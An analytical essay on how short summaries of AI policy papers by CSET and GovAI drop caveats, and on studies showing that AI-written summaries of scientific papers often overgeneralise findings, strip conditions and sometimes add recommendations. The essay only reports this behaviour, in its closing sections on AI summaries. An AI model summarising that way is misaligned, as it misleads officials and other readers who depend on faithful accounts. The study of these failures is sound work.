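A summary a tenth the length of a paper has to leave out most of it. An omission is a fault only if knowing the missing detail would change an official's decision. Two pairs of texts, one from CSET and one from GovAI, show how often such omissions are likely to happen.

### CSET's report and one-pager on uncertainty

Rudner and Toner's June 2024 report is about "uncertainty quantification", which means getting an AI model to indicate how likely its answer is to be wrong. CSET's one-page summary of the report is about a tenth as long. The field moves too quickly for either text to be a good guide to today's methods, but together they are still a useful example of how a report gets shortened.

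A model is "calibrated" if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of the eye scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten show disease. "Distribution shift" means that the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. For example, a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then used in Boston probably had no snow in its training data. Rudner and Toner write that calibration is achievable in the laboratory and that distribution shift makes it hard elsewhere. CSET's one-pager defines each term accurately in one sentence.

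Both texts then describe four methods. Deterministic methods train a model to express high uncertainty about selected examples of unfamiliar data. No training set can include every kind of unfamiliar data, so a model trained on one hospital's images may still fail on images from another hospital's equipment. CSET omits the hospital example but loses little, because it keeps the point that these methods are not reliable for all kinds of data.

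The one-pager leaves out more about model ensembling, which compares the predictions of several models and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. CSET correctly says that this can be expensive and has no mathematical guarantees, but doesn't tell officials how the method goes wrong. Rudner and Toner explain that all the models may agree on the same wrong answer, which creates a false impression of confidence. The one-pager omits this explanation and their advice that ensembling often works well enough to be worth using, but that nobody should rely on it where the user has to trust the system to spot its own likely failures.

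Conformal prediction produces a range and guarantees how often such ranges will contain the right answer. A weather model might forecast a maximum temperature of 82 to 88°F, with a guarantee that 95 out of 100 similar forecasts will be correct. The guarantee holds only if the data in use come from the same source as the training data. Rudner and Toner write that the method's assumptions "often do not hold", which CSET changes to "unlikely to hold in the real world". CSET's wording is stronger but seems fair, because Rudner and Toner also say that the usual assumptions would fail in all the example applications for which they want better uncertainty estimates.

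More seriously, the one-pager leaves out Rudner and Toner's warning that it is often impossible to detect when the assumptions have failed. An official who has read only the one-pager might sensibly ask a supplier to watch for such failures and switch the system off when they occur, without knowing that the supplier often can't detect them.

The last method, Bayesian inference, gives each of a model's internal settings a spread of possible values instead of a single one. According to Rudner and Toner, the exact calculation would represent the model's uncertainty accurately but is infeasible for modern neural networks, and the approximations researchers use instead don't guarantee that accuracy. CSET says only that the method is "difficult to use" for most large networks, which makes it sound as though enough effort and computing power could secure the guarantee.

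The two texts also differ on what to expect in future. Rudner and Toner tell readers not to expect a perfect solution, because distribution shift may always keep AI systems from recognising the limits of their knowledge "with complete certainty". In the one-pager, CSET says "there is more work to be done". A regulator could conclude that the problem is temporary and put off requiring human review until the methods improve.

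The one-pager omits some of the report's good news as well as some of its bad news. Rudner and Toner report that methods designed to improve models' estimates of their own uncertainty do so in most settings, and they expect the subject to become a practical engineering problem over time. The one-pager says only that improvement is possible.

The full report is itself a simplified account of technical research. Rudner and Toner say in an endnote that, for simplicity, they discuss only classification problems, in which a model chooses between categories. They give the exact condition for the conformal guarantee in another endnote and describe it more loosely in the main text. They also tell readers they are welcome to skip the technical section, which contains the warnings about shared wrong answers and undetectable failures. An official could therefore read the rest of the full report and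 miss both warnings, although Rudner and Toner do warn in a later section that a model showing high confidence may be wrong.

### GovAI's paper and post on supervision

Under the supervision Wills proposes, officials could obtain information that AI companies do not publish, and would have discretion over how to act on it, from giving informal advice to delaying the release of a system. In the abstract of *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he says that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving public servants so much discretion, and supervision could actually achieve it.

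The post keeps the main objections. In his introduction Wills names four: companies may come to dominate the officials who supervise them, the scope of supervision may grow, shared information may create security weaknesses, and officials may use their discretion arbitrarily. He lists the drawbacks again further down, adding that companies may not know how to comply and that overzealous supervisors could block useful innovations.

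Readers of the post get less help in judging how serious the problems with supervision are. Wills states in the introduction that none of them is strong enough to undermine the promise of supervision, and most of his argument for this is in the full article. For example, the article lists specific ways to keep supervisors from becoming too close to companies, such as moving them to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before they can work for one they supervised. In the post, he asks more generally for care in designing the system and in hiring.

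Wills does not present the three conditions as a test that an official could apply. Wills says instead that supervision suits industries in which regulators face uncertainty and need to build expertise, which describes many industries. An official could use the post to support supervising small AI companies, or some other new technology, without first asking whether ordinary rules would be enough.

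The central claim gets weaker as the text gets shorter. In the abstract, supervision of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic is "warranted" because no other form of regulation can strike the right balance. In the post, Wills calls it "an especially promising approach". The only sentence on the paper in GovAI's annual report describes supervision as "a potentially good approach".

This is safer than exaggeration, but it still misrepresents the paper. Someone who thinks supervision is one promising option among several will not realise that Wills considers the alternatives inadequate. That is probably the paper's most disputable claim, and so the one an official would most want to check.

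### Which losses could mislead a decision

Leaving out a finding's conditions seems the most dangerous omission, because the reader has no sign that anything is missing. Suppose a health agency is choosing software to read scans, and the supplier says five models agree on almost every diagnosis. An official who knows only that ensembling has "no mathematical guarantees" might still take the agreement as good evidence, while one who knows that models can share a mistake would ask how often these five are wrong together. Omitting Wills's conditions could similarly lead a government to grant wide powers where narrower ones would have been enough.

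Leaving out uncertainty usually does less harm in these two pairs. CSET's readers still learn that no method is perfect, which should make them cautious about buying a system today. They are more likely to make mistakes when planning several years ahead, because they may expect a complete solution that Rudner and Toner think may never come.

Neither pair clearly shows a third kind of loss, in which a finding turns into a recommendation. Wills already recommends supervision in the paper. On ensembling, CSET did the reverse, turning advice about when to rely on the method into a description of it. Clare and colleagues likewise left the practical steps out of their post on benefit sharing. Judging by these few examples, officials may have more reason to complain about think tanks cutting advice than inventing it.

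CSET and GovAI could reply that a summary has to omit things and that both of theirs link to the full text. This is a good defence for readers willing to follow the link, such as the subject experts in government who, according to Toner, want details and evidence, but it is weak for everyone else. In the trial with US state legislators, only about one in six of those who viewed the email clicked through to a one-page brief, and presumably fewer would go on from a one-pager to a twelve-page report. The link in CSET's one-pager also leads to a web page that reproduces the report's introduction, so readers have to download the report to find the caveats about each method.

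The short versions had room for the most important points they omit. In one page, CSET says twice that existing methods are imperfect and three times that research should continue. It could have cut one of these sentences to make room to say that failures often go undetected. Wills lists his objections twice, and a single list would have left space for the three conditions. Readers seem to notice a prominent caveat, as they did with the one about biofortification on the first page of the nutrition brief.

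### Summaries written by AI

Some officials already use AI to shorten documents, but evidence on how many is incomplete. On 29 October 2026 GovAI announced the results of a survey of 185 officials, reporting that most government workers use AI every day for "routine tasks" and that a lack of trust in its accuracy and security is holding back wider use. Those tasks could easily include summarising documents, but the announcement does not mention it.

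Summarising texts and information was the most common use of generative AI in a 2024 survey of US public-sector workers by the consultancy EY, at 62%. McCue (2026), in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use*, describes a Pennsylvania programme that trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT. The state reported that they saved an average of 95 minutes when they used it to draft and summarise long documents.

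It is less clear how many officials use AI at all. McCue also describes a report on an American organisation that has trained more than 250,000 public servants. Nearly two-thirds of participants in that report said they had no experience of generative AI at work. This is hard to reconcile with daily use by most government workers, although people who sign up for training are probably less experienced than average. In Britain, Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025) reports that more than half of public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs use generative AI in their daily work. More than 40% had encountered errors it caused.

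The best evidence on how AI summaries treat caveats comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries that ten AI models wrote of papers from leading scientific and medical journals, and looked for three ways of broadening a result. A summary might remove a number or other limit on who the result covers, turning a finding about certain patients into one about patients in general. It might put a result into the present tense, as if it held everywhere. Or it might turn a description into a recommendation.

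One model-written summary described the diabetes drug dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original paper reported that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. The summary left out the doses, the period and the body mass index result, and added a general claim of safety.

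Such changes were common, but their frequency varied greatly between models. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's contained one. They report that summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. That description is slightly too favorable to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since 40 of its 100 summaries contained a broad conclusion and the difference only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

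Asking for accuracy mostly made the summaries worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number of DeepSeek's summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an exception, the number fell from 31 to 24. An official who asks for accuracy may therefore gain false confidence in the summary.

The models rarely turned findings into recommendations. Peters and Chin-Yee give separate counts for four older models, which each summarised 200 abstracts. With the simple request, each model added a recommendation in three to six summaries and removed one in four to ten. The most common change was the loss of a number or other limit, so dropped conditions appear to be the main danger in AI summaries as well.

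The most relevant result for a think tank is a comparison of AI and human summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 full medical articles that specialists had summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the specialists'. So people who know a subject can shorten a paper without stretching its results. But these specialists were writing for other doctors, and a think tank that wants the attention of busy officials may be more tempted to exaggerate.

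Peters and Chin-Yee did not test any AI policy papers. They also did not judge whether the broader claims were true, and a change of tense is often harmless. Under their method, GovAI's announcement of its survey would probably count as a broader claim, because it generalizes from 185 officials to what "most government workers" are doing. That may be reasonable if the sample was representative.

The age of the models tested is a bigger limitation. Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, and AI companies have since released much more capable systems. These may well be better at keeping the conditions attached to a finding, but readers cannot assume so, because most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones.

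Later research is mixed. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that very short AI summaries of scientific papers varied greatly in length and could be harder to read than the original abstracts. It recommends that a person check them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes that AI has largely solved summarising, but it also cites several studies that support that view, in which people preferred AI summaries to human ones and the AI summaries contained fewer invented facts.

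A summary that invents no facts can still drop a condition, and a dropped condition is harder to notice than an invented fact. A reader who checks the paper will not find an invented number there, but a claim missing its conditions will look familiar. How much harm this does depends partly on the reader. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople and scientists interpret unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently, so an official may take a sentence to mean something its author did not intend.

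Unlike a one-pager, an AI system can be questioned. An official who gave it Rudner and Toner's report could ask whether a hospital would be able to tell when conformal prediction had failed, and the answer is in the report. But the official would have to think of the question first, and nothing in CSET's one-pager would prompt it.
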